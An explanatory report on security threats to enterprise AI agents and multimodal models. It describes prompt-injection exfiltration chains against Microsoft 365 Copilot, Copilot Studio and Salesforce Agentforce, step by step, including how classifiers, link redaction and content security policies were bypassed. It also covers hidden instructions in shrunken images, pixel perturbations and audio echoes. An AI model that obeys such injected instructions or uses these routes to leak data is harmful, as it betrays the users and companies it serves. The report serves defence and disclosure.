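# Securing multimodal models and multi-agent workflows in companies: attack surfaces and controls

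## How companies connect models to their systems, and where attackers can get in

The security of multimodal models and multi-agent workflows deals with AI systems that read material from outside a company and then act inside it, by filing records, sending mail or moving money. These systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, how it continues. A multimodal model also takes in images, audio or video. It can read the order number from a photograph of a delivery note without a separate scanning program.

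A model on its own only produces output, so it cannot open a file or pay a bill. Companies use it for office work by wrapping it in ordinary software that carries out the actions specified in its output. The result is an agent, which is a model run in a loop that chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Each part widens the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in.

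### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how one coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, works. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools (each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts) and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function such as reading a file. If it is a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a message to the user. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

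Codex resends the conversation so far at every step, up to a limit called the context window. A hostile sentence in a file the agent opened at step two is therefore still in the prompt at step forty. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which may or may not include the sentence.

The software around the model has to enforce any hard limits on what the agent can do. Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which files and network connections a program can reach. Bolin notes that it covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user adds, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them, have to enforce their own limits, so an agent described as sandboxed may still have tools that run outside the sandbox.

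For larger jobs, companies add an orchestrator, a program or agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent plans the work, starts several subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context window, and compiles their findings. After a one-line instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Each subagent returns a condensed report. If a web page has misled a subagent, the lead agent sees only that report, not the page itself.

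Business versions add tracking and checks. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes a loan-underwriting system in which an orchestration layer assigns data extraction and credit scoring to worker agents, tracks their progress and checks their outputs against a schema, a fixed description of what each field may contain. Agents can pass work to one another through a standard such as the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). The paper, whose authors work for the vendor Skan AI, presents the schema check as a way to stop invalid data from spreading. The check would catch a missing amount but not a correctly formatted bank account number that belongs to a thief.

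### One invoice, three agents

A fictional manufacturer buys brackets from a small supplier and has automated its accounts department with an orchestrator and three agents. An invoice moves through the department as follows.

1. The supplier emails a scanned invoice to the accounts mailbox. Outside content enters here: the sender's name, the subject line, the body of the mail and everything in the image, including print too faint for a person to notice.
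2. The orchestrator collects the mail, using a credential for the mailbox, and sends the scan to the reading agent with a task message. The task is to extract the supplier's name, the order number, the amount and the bank account.
3. The reading agent, which runs on a multimodal model, sends those fields to the ledger agent, along with a free-text line for remarks. This is an internal message, but the supplier chose most of the words in it.
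4. The ledger agent logs in to the accounting system with a second credential, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's record, and books it. More outside content can enter at this point, since suppliers fill in parts of their own records. The agent also consults its memory, a file of notes from earlier invoices.
5. The ledger agent sends an approval message to the payment agent. The payment agent uses a third credential to submit a bank transfer, then emails a confirmation to the supplier.

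The payment agent does not receive the scan and acts only on one agent's account of what another agent reported. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would end the automation at step 4 and have a clerk make the transfer. The version with an automated transfer is a more useful example because it includes nearly everything that can go wrong.

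### Identity, permission and the confused deputy

Every handover in the workflow needs two checks. Authentication establishes who is calling; for example, the payment agent verifies that an approval came from the ledger agent. Authorization establishes what the caller may do, such as whether the ledger agent may approve a transfer of 40,000 euros. The usual credential is an access token, which lets its holder use a service within a stated scope. Companies commonly issue these tokens through a standard called OAuth. A service accepts the common kind of token from anyone who presents it, so a thief who copies the token also gets the access.

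Least privilege means giving a user, program or agent only the permissions its task needs. The reading agent needs one file, not the rest of the mailbox. The ledger agent needs to book invoices but not to edit suppliers' bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate also says each agent should have its own cryptographic keys, credentials should expire when the job is done, and the system should check permission at every request. If the system checks only at start-up, an old permission stays in force and an attacker can use it later.

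All of these controls can work perfectly and the money can still go to the wrong place, because none of them establishes whose purpose the caller is serving. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which gave this problem its name, describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a user gave the billing file's name for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the bills to be overwritten because the compiler had permission to write there.

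A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the extra permission. The same thing happens to an agent when an administrator connects one more tool.

A hypothetical case in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance resembles the invoice workflow. A procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents have come to trust its outputs. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The attack takes longer to detect because the audit log shows a trusted agent doing its ordinary work.

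Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a separate "capability" for each file, a reference that both identifies the file and permits writing to it. The user would supply the capability for the debugging output, and the system would supply the one for the statistics. This works because the compiler's code already kept its two jobs separate and lacked only a way to express the difference, whereas a language model has no such separation.

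### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text, image or audio content that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It is direct when the person using the model types it in, and indirect when it arrives in material the model was asked to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. Without needing any access to the system, a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. On an invoice, the equivalent would be small print instructing the software to replace the supplier's bank details.

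Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which an attacker tricks a model directly into saying something embarrassing or forbidden (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). He finds that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the model maker's problem. In the invoice workflow, it is the manufacturer's problem, because the manufacturer could lose money.

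Model makers try to mark which text has authority. Every item in a Codex prompt has a role, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. Agents add another role for material returned by tools. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) calls these role boundaries the intended defence and shows why they can fail. The model receives its instructions, the user's request, retrieved pages and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream of tokens, which also contains the role labels. Training makes the model likely to follow the labels, but no separate mechanism enforces them. The paper reports that role confusion, in which the model mistakes low-privilege text for text from a higher role, predicts which injections succeed.

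Language models lack the protection that databases have against SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's entry directly into a query, any SQL commands in the entry can run as part of it. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the command and the entry to the database separately, so the database engine never interprets the entry as a command. A language model only predicts the next token and doesn't distinguish data from instructions. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and, judging from how current models work, thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection because the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix.

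Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because he sees the same underlying problem in both, the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because he too knows of no fully reliable prevention. He distrusts products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate that is unacceptable in web security because an attacker can rephrase and try again.

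Because no cure exists, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker may end up in control of every tool the model can call, and to limit the damage with ordinary, deterministic code. Marking outside text as data is worth doing because it makes attacks harder. Blocking known phrases achieves little, since there are endless ways to reword them. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, interim advice from the NCSC in August 2026 also emphasised sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access.

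The invoice workflow shows how hard the rule of thumb is to follow. A supplier is allowed to submit an invoice and perhaps ask about its status. The reading agent can do its job with only those permissions, but the ledger agent needs more because it has to look at internal records while handling the supplier's text.

### Testing the workflow against the lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for one kind of harm, data theft. An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then place an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker. The data can leave through an email, a web request, an image that the agent loads from the attacker's server or a link that a user clicks.

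Each of the manufacturer's agents appears to pass when checked separately. The reading agent handles untrusted content, but it has one file and no network connection. The ledger agent can see prices, orders and every supplier's details, but it opens no attachments and sends no mail. The payment agent can reach the outside world, but it holds little private data apart from its bank access. The workflow as a whole fails because the connections the company built between these agents give an attacker a route through it. Small print on the scan could contain an instruction to add the current price list to the approval message "for reference". That instruction could end up in the remarks line and from there in the ledger agent's prompt. The payment agent then copies the remarks into its confirmation email.

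The company could close most of the route by removing the remarks line and sending a fixed confirmation text to the address on file. That would not prevent a transfer to the wrong account, which requires no data to leave. Willison has conceded that the trifecta covers data theft but not the other harm an agent with tools can do. He considers Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* a neat fix. The rule allows an agent no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision.

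The payment agent has sensitive access and changes state. Whether it also processes untrustworthy input depends on where the bank account number came from. If the ledger agent ignored the number on the invoice and used the one on file, and no agent can edit that file, the number is as reliable as the company's own records. If the number came from the scan, two agents have copied it without making it more reliable. In that case, the rule calls for supervised execution, meaning a person must approve the transfer before it runs. This approval adds little protection if the clerk sees only the ledger agent's summary.

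### The attack surfaces

An attacker who wants to influence this workflow, or one like it, has six places to try:

- Inputs: mail, scans, recordings, web pages and any record that an outsider can fill in.
- Tools: the functions an agent can call, the results they return and their descriptions, which the model reads as text. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.
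- Identities: the keys and access tokens of agents and users, especially long-lived ones that several agents share.
- Inter-agent messages: an attacker may forge, alter or replay them, or get a genuine agent to send a harmful one.
- Loaded software and memory: third-party packages, tools published under names that resemble legitimate ones, and notes that an agent keeps from earlier work.
- Outbound channels: email, web requests, image addresses, links and payments.

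## Microsoft 365 Copilot: leaking company data through an assistant that reads mail and files

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, Teams chats and the files they can open in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. It then adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt alongside the question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can query Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searches those emails too.

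### EchoLeak: one email, no click

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found a way to steal data through Copilot with a single email. The team named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public documents (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, and it was publicly disclosed on 11 June.

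*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that starts with an email to an employee. When the employee asks Copilot about a topic the email seems to cover, Copilot retrieves the email as relevant material. The email contains instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's answer then includes an image with that address. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, the request carries the information into the server's log. The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything.

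The attacker also needs Copilot to retrieve the email. Retrieval systems commonly store each passage as a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, then fetch the passages nearest to the question. A short email occupies only one point, so few questions land near it. Aim Labs wrote a long email that such a system would split into several passages. Each part was disguised as a guide to a different HR topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions.

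Aim Labs also considered altering characters at random to spread the passages out. With an OpenAI embedding model, which represents texts as points in a space, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the model's score for two unrelated topics. Aim Labs could not tune this method to Copilot because it did not know which embedding model Copilot used, but the plain headings were enough.

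### Why four defences failed

Microsoft had put several barriers in the way, and Aim Labs got past them one at a time.

The first was a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them from reaching Copilot. Aim Labs worded the email as if its instructions were for the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Business mail is full of requests to look something up and pass it on, so the injection was hard to distinguish from ordinary mail by wording alone. Ravia adds that good training sets of real injections are scarce.

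The next defense was link redaction, which removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the employee could click on them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text formatting notation that allows several ways of writing a link. The filter caught the usual form, where the address directly follows the link text, but missed the forms that put the address elsewhere in the answer. This let an attacker show the employee a working link, though the employee still had to click it.

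An image doesn't need a click, because browsers load images automatically. Copilot applied its redaction to images too, but the same gap let them through. A filter that ran after the notation had been converted into links and images would have found the same address whichever form the answer used.

The last barrier was the content security policy, a list that a web page gives the browser of the sites from which it may load images and other content. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, so the browser blocked requests to it. But the list included dozens of Microsoft addresses, some with a wildcard that allowed every site under a domain.

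Aim Labs searched the services allowed by the content security policy for one that would fetch an outside address on request. It found one in SharePoint, but that worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It also found a Teams service that didn't require this. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Teams server then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. A content security policy controls where the browser connects, but not what a permitted server does next.

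Copilot normally cites the sources of an answer, and a citation might have led the employee to the strange email. But the email included an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

Ravia calls the fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. Copilot was acting as a confused deputy. Willison (2025) counted the leak as another case of the lethal trifecta and noted that a dozen products had already had leaks of this type. Aim Labs added a complete attack chain through a major product that got past the filters Microsoft had installed.

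Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, which gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia, of Aim Security, wrote that the team knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. But in the questions and answers on its *EchoLeak* page, the company blamed Copilot's default configuration and said that organisations could exclude outside email or use data loss prevention tags. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced options to restrict outside communications. If so, Ravia's statement could be right for the time before the fix, and the company's for the time after.

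### SearchLeak and CoSnitch: a prompt inside a link

A year after EchoLeak, *SearchLeak* (2026), published by the security company Varonis on 15 June, showed that an attacker could target Copilot without the email that EchoLeak required. The attack starts with a link to Microsoft's own site, which ordinary phishing filters are unlikely to block. Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a query in its web address. The feature was meant for search terms, but Copilot treated any text there as a prompt and ran it when the page opened.

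With SearchLeak, the attacker could therefore write the employee's request and decide what Copilot looked for. An attacker using EchoLeak had to wait for the employee to ask a suitable question, and could take only what was in Copilot's context at that moment. In the SearchLeak demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mail and put the subject line of a message into an image address. Subject lines can be sensitive because some services put one-time login codes in them.

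Microsoft tried to keep images out of answers by wrapping the output in a marker that makes a browser display code as plain text. But it added the marker only after the answer was complete. Browsers show an answer piece by piece as it arrives, so the image request had already gone out. The content security policy should have stopped that request, but it allowed Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address a user supplies. Bing's server then connected to the attacker, as the Teams server had in EchoLeak.

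Bing was already on the list of allowed sites that Ravia published in 2025. Anyone who checked that list after EchoLeak for services that fetch outside addresses could have found this route.

Only one of SearchLeak's three steps, the prompt in the link, was specific to AI. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes how Varonis had already used this step against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis was surprised to find that it also worked in the enterprise product. The Next Web reported that Microsoft registered SearchLeak as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, describes the finding as a research demonstration and notes that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers.

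Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a third flaw, which took longer to fix. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. The flaw is in Copilot Personal, not the enterprise assistant, but it matters to companies because employees can connect Copilot Personal to accounts that hold work material, including Gmail, Google Drive, calendars and OneDrive.

In this product, a prompt in a link normally only filled the input box, and the user had to press Enter to run it. Varonis repeatedly asked Copilot why a prompt could not run by itself, and one of the answers included an undocumented setting that Copilot described as disabled. When the researchers added that setting to a link, the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded.

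The method of extracting the data was simpler than in SearchLeak. Copilot can open a web page to summarise it. The injected prompt was an instruction to collect data from the connected accounts, encode it in a web address and "summarise" that address. In one test, the data was the body of an email containing a password. The request came from Copilot itself and involved no image, so a content security policy in the browser did not apply. All three leaks ended with a Microsoft service requesting an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen data.

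Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch, but this is limited reassurance. Varonis says the outgoing request looks like Copilot's request for any other page, so a company checking its network records afterwards would have little to search for.

### The sensitivity-label fault: a failure without an attacker

Organisations can put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on mail and files, and set data loss prevention (DLP) policies to stop Copilot from processing items with those labels. For several weeks in early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails despite such policies, without any attacker involved.

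Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and blamed a code error. Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* reports that Copilot was picking up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders regardless of their label, and that other folders seemed unaffected. This still exposed some incoming mail, because sent replies usually quote the original message.

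VentureBeat dates the exposure from 21 January to 18 February and names the United Kingdom's National Health Service among the organisations affected. The exposure may have started earlier, because 21 January is when customers first reported the problem. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

Microsoft said that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this defence misses the reason companies use confidentiality labels. Both points can be true, because two separate rules apply to each message. The first determines which people may read it, and Microsoft says this rule held. The second determines whether Copilot may process it for a person who is allowed to read it, and this rule failed.

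A company may want the second rule because an executive who is allowed to open a draft about planned redundancies might otherwise forward a summary on another subject that includes the draft's contents. The rule also limits what an attack can reach. EchoLeak could take only what retrieval had placed in the context, so a working label would have protected a confidential draft. During those weeks, an attack of that type could have taken the draft.

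Labels had gaps even when the software worked as intended. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, content excluded from Copilot in certain Office programs is still available to it elsewhere, for example in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who checked only that Copilot in Word refused a labelled document could have wrongly concluded that Copilot would refuse it everywhere.

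### Public forms in Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce

In the cases so far, the assistant could read a great deal but could not send mail directly, so the attacks needed images and fetched pages to get data out. Companies also build their own agents and often give them an email tool. In April 2026, Capsule Security reported two leaks from such agents.

The first, ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how text in a SharePoint form could trigger an agent's connected actions and send customer data to an address the attacker controlled. The attacker needed no account. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces advisory data that lists the flaw as "Not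 Exploited".

The second, PipeLeak, worked in much the same way in Agentforce, the agent platform of Salesforce, which many companies use to keep customer records. Prospective customers enter their details in a public form on a company's website, and Salesforce stores each submission as a "lead". An attacker writes instructions into the form. When an employee later asks the agent to review the lead, the agent follows the instructions and emails other leads' data to the attacker.

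PipeLeak followed an earlier leak through the same kind of form. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that Noma Labs had hidden instructions in the description field of an Agentforce lead form the previous September. That attack involved bypassing the content security policy, which PipeLeak did not need to do because it had an email tool available.

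Accounts differ on whether Microsoft's patch for ShareLeak worked. According to Claw Times, Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, but the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". In a CSO Online report reposted on longform.social, by contrast, Capsule found that data leaked even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour as suspicious, and Microsoft patched the flaw after Capsule disclosed it.

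An alert that doesn't stop the email is a weakness in the product Capsule originally tested, whereas a leak after 15 January would mean that the patch was incomplete. The CSO account supports the first, but a shortened version of it could easily suggest the second. Claw Times also calls the patch four months old, although its own dates put it at three. The claim that the patch failed therefore needs better evidence.

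Doubts about such patches are still reasonable. In an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the security company Zenity described an earlier Copilot Studio leak that Microsoft had also fixed. Zenity's attack text no longer worked, but the company's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that blocked that text. Such a fix doesn't change what the agent can access or how it can send data out.

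According to Claw Times, Salesforce told VentureBeat that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for email actions by agents. Confirmation is the more useful measure because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. An employee who asked for a review of one lead has a fair chance of noticing a request to email a list of leads to an unknown address. That chance drops if the agent sends dozens of routine emails a day, or if the employee, like the clerk in the invoice workflow, sees only an agent's summary.

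### Permission checks at retrieval

Copilot searches with the permissions of the employee who is using it. This prevents a junior clerk from using it to find the directors' salaries. It did not stop EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because those attacks used the victim's permissions to retrieve data the victim was allowed to see.

Permissions do limit the size of a leak. According to Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list*, many small administration teams had put off cleaning up overshared file libraries and old project sites because this material tended to go unnoticed until someone searched for it. Copilot searches all of it, both for the employee and for anyone who hijacks the employee's session. Removing access that people no longer need reduces the loss from every flaw of this type, including undiscovered ones.

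A company can also keep Copilot from retrieving certain material, even for people who are allowed to read it. VentureBeat recommends Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that removes chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot's reach. A document that never enters the prompt cannot leak from it, whether through an attack or a bug. The setting would not have helped with the label fault, which occurred in mail folders, because it covers only SharePoint sites.

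For mail, VentureBeat recommends testing the rule. An administrator puts labelled test messages in several folders, asks Copilot about them every month and checks that it cannot find them. The test has to include Sent Items and Drafts, because Copilot would have passed an inbox-only test throughout January and February.

### Separating outside mail from internal files

Reddy and Gujral propose separating sources by origin. Copilot would answer from internal material by default and use outside mail only when the employee asks for it, without mixing the two in one answer. An email from an unknown sender would then never appear in the same prompt as internal project files, so EchoLeak would fail even if no classifier detected it.

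A milder version puts tags around outside text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. This keeps Copilot more useful, but it has the same weakness as the role labels in a prompt.

Strict separation also blocks some legitimate work. An employee preparing to negotiate with a supplier, for example, wants the supplier's emails and the company's own cost figures in the same answer, which the rule forbids. A company could allow the combination for that one request but block images, links and outgoing requests in the answer, so the employee would get the comparison as plain text.

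Separation by source would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the instructions arrived as the employee's own query and no outside document was involved. An equivalent measure for this attack is for the page to show a query from a link and wait for the employee to submit it. This protection is weak because few people read a long query before pressing Enter, but it stops a prompt from running as soon as the page opens.

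The form-reading agents are harder to separate because their job is to process text from strangers. But an agent reviewing one lead does not need to query the others, so the company can limit its access to that lead's record.

### Closing the outbound channels

A successful injection is a much smaller problem if it cannot send anything out. Reddy and Gujral rate eight measures against the steps of EchoLeak and expect four to stop the final theft: a strict content security policy, lists of permitted addresses, a proxy that loads only images with a valid signature, and human review of outside content. These are predictions, since they ran no experiments. They also expect source separation to fail at that last step, which seems inconsistent with their argument that EchoLeak could not work if outside mail stayed out of internal answers. The ratings make more sense if one assumes the attacker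 has already got past the separation.

Anyone maintaining a list of permitted sites has to judge each site by what its services do. Teams and Bing would both fetch a URL on a stranger's behalf, even though Microsoft's ownership made them look safe. Varonis advises treating any permitted site that does this as a route through which data could leak. It also advises cleaning the model's output as the browser displays it, because SearchLeak's image had loaded before the safeguard ran.

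Neither measure covers requests that the assistant makes itself, as in CoSnitch. One remedy would be to let Copilot open only web addresses that appear in full in the user's request. The attacker in CoSnitch could supply the first part of the address but did not know the password that completed it, so the full address could not have appeared in the request. For an agent with an email tool, the equivalent is a fixed list of recipients, with human confirmation for anyone else.

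Customers cannot make most of these changes, because Microsoft decides which sites Copilot's pages may contact and when its filters run. They have more control over what Copilot can access. Varonis recommends reviewing which applications employees have connected to Copilot and removing those they do not need.

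## Instructions hidden in images, audio and screenshots

The attacks on Copilot, Copilot Studio and Agentforce used written text, which a filter can at least scan. Multimodal models also act on the content of images and recordings, so an attacker can send them material that the person who uploaded the file never saw or heard.

An attacker can put readable words in an image, such as small print on a scan, or prepare the image so that words appear only when software processes it. An attacker can also change the pixels slightly so that the model gives a different answer, even though the image contains no words at any size.

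### Images that change when software shrinks them

AI systems often shrink large images before passing them to the model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used this step to hide instructions in images. The images look harmless at full size but show text once a system shrinks them.

Shrinking an image replaces each group of pixels with a single pixel. A common method, bicubic interpolation, calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of the 16 original pixels around it, some of which count far more than others. An attacker who knows the weights can control the result by changing only the pixels that count most.

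In a toy example, brightness runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and each block of 16 pixels shrinks to one. The four middle pixels have a weight of 0.22 each and the twelve outer pixels 0.01 each, so the weights add up to 1.

```
Block A                  Block B
20   20   20   20        50   50   50   50
20  100  100   20        50   10   10   50
20  100  100   20        50   10   10   50
20   20   20   20        50   50   50   50
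```

At a normal viewing distance, a person sees roughly the plain average of each block. That average is 40 in both blocks, so they look like the same grey. After shrinking, block A has a brightness of 4 × 0.22 × 100 + 12 × 0.01 × 20 = 90.4, which is nearly white. Block B has a brightness of 4 × 0.22 × 10 + 12 × 0.01 × 50 = 14.8, which is nearly black. An attacker could build the background of a message from blocks like A and the letters from blocks like B. The user would see a plain grey area, while the model would receive dark text on a light background.

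The actual weights depend on the resizing method and the library that implements it. Trail of Bits therefore had to identify each product's method first, using test images of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which different methods distort in different ways. Its tool, Anamorpher, then calculates the pixel changes. For bicubic interpolation, it starts with a picture that has large dark areas and adjusts the pixels with the highest weights. When a system shrinks the picture, the dark background turns red and the letters of the hidden instruction stay black.

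The attack worked on Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent), Vertex AI Studio (Google's console for working with models), Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI product Genspark. Trail of Bits describes data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI. In that case, a user uploaded an image whose hidden text made the model call tools from Zapier, a service that connects applications, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

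Gemini CLI accessed Zapier's tools through an MCP server, and the default configuration for that server approved every tool call automatically. Without this setting, the user would have seen a request to email calendar data right after uploading a picture. Gemini CLI also showed no preview of the shrunken image, while Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size image instead of the version the model received.

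### Tests on newer models

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests a related attack on newer models. An image generator works letters into busy textures such as woven cloth or dense leaves, and the letters become easier to read when shrinking the image removes the fine detail. The images don't target the weights of one resizing method.

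Zhao and colleagues counted a success when a model did not report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk. The average success rate across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash was 58.75 percent at 64 × 64 pixels, 17.68 percent at 128 × 128 and 5.60 percent at 336 × 336. An invoice shrunk to 64 pixels across would be illegible, so an accounts department would have no reason to use that size.

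These rates measure how often the models could read the hidden text, since the test prompt asked each model what text it could see. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages visited by agents, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden text in about two thirds of cases but acted in the attacker's interest in only 4 percent, compared with 2.33 percent in the baseline. GPT-4o took harmful actions in 3.67 percent of cases.

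The results don't show how well Trail of Bits' images would work today. Those images depend on exact pixel weights rather than on a general loss of detail, so they might succeed at sizes where a model can still read an invoice.

### Pixel changes without any words

In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe CrossMPI, an attack that leaves no text for a person or a scanner to find. They keep the user's question about a photograph unchanged and alter the photograph's colour values by around 16 steps on a scale of 255, until the model responds as if it had been asked a different question about a different picture. In one set of tests, the aim was to make the model respond as if the user had asked which animal was in a picture of a sheep.

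A multimodal model converts an image into lists of numbers, places them beside the tokens of the question and passes everything through a series of layers. Yang and colleagues found that the model combines image and question mostly in the middle layers. Their program adjusts the pixels until the numbers in three of those layers resemble the ones the attacker's own question and picture would produce. Targeting the middle layers helps only a little. On one model, the attack succeeded in 90.16 percent of cases when it targeted the middle layers, compared with 89.20 percent for the early layers and 87.25 percent for the final ones.

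The reported success rate of 66.36 percent is an average over six open models and three image datasets. Five of the six are older models such as BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest, the attack succeeded in 13 to 29 percent of cases, and an earlier attack did better on two of the three datasets. The attacker in these tests had no access to the target model and prepared the images on other public models, but knew the user's exact question and the original photograph. The average also uses the results from whichever public model worked best against each target, and a real attacker would have to guess which one that was.

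The tests also involved simple answers such as "cat" or "phone". Nobody made an agent send an email or pay a bill this way, so CrossMPI is weak evidence so far of a threat to office systems. The attack matters more to a company that runs an open model with a fixed, guessable prompt, because an attacker could practise on an identical copy.

### Recordings that carry instructions

Anyone who listens to a recording can hear an instruction spoken in it. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead disguised the instruction as a slight echo. They assume the attacker controls only the recording, such as a music clip or one participant's sound in an online meeting, and doesn't know what the user will ask the model to do with it.

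The attacker chooses what the model should output, for example a tool call that downloads a file. A program then runs a recording through a copy of the model, measures how far the output is from that target and adjusts the sound. It repeats this 2,000 or 3,000 times, using 100 different user requests so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. It also favours adjustments that increase the recording's influence on the output. The adjustments are short echoes, calculated separately for each fifth of a second, so that a voice seems to come from a room with slightly different acoustics.

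Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models with 100 requests they had not used to prepare the recordings. The attack's average success rate ranged from 79 to 96 percent, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. SpeechGPT was the exception, with rates between 15 and 42 percent. The team attributes this to the model's vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves an attacker less to adjust.

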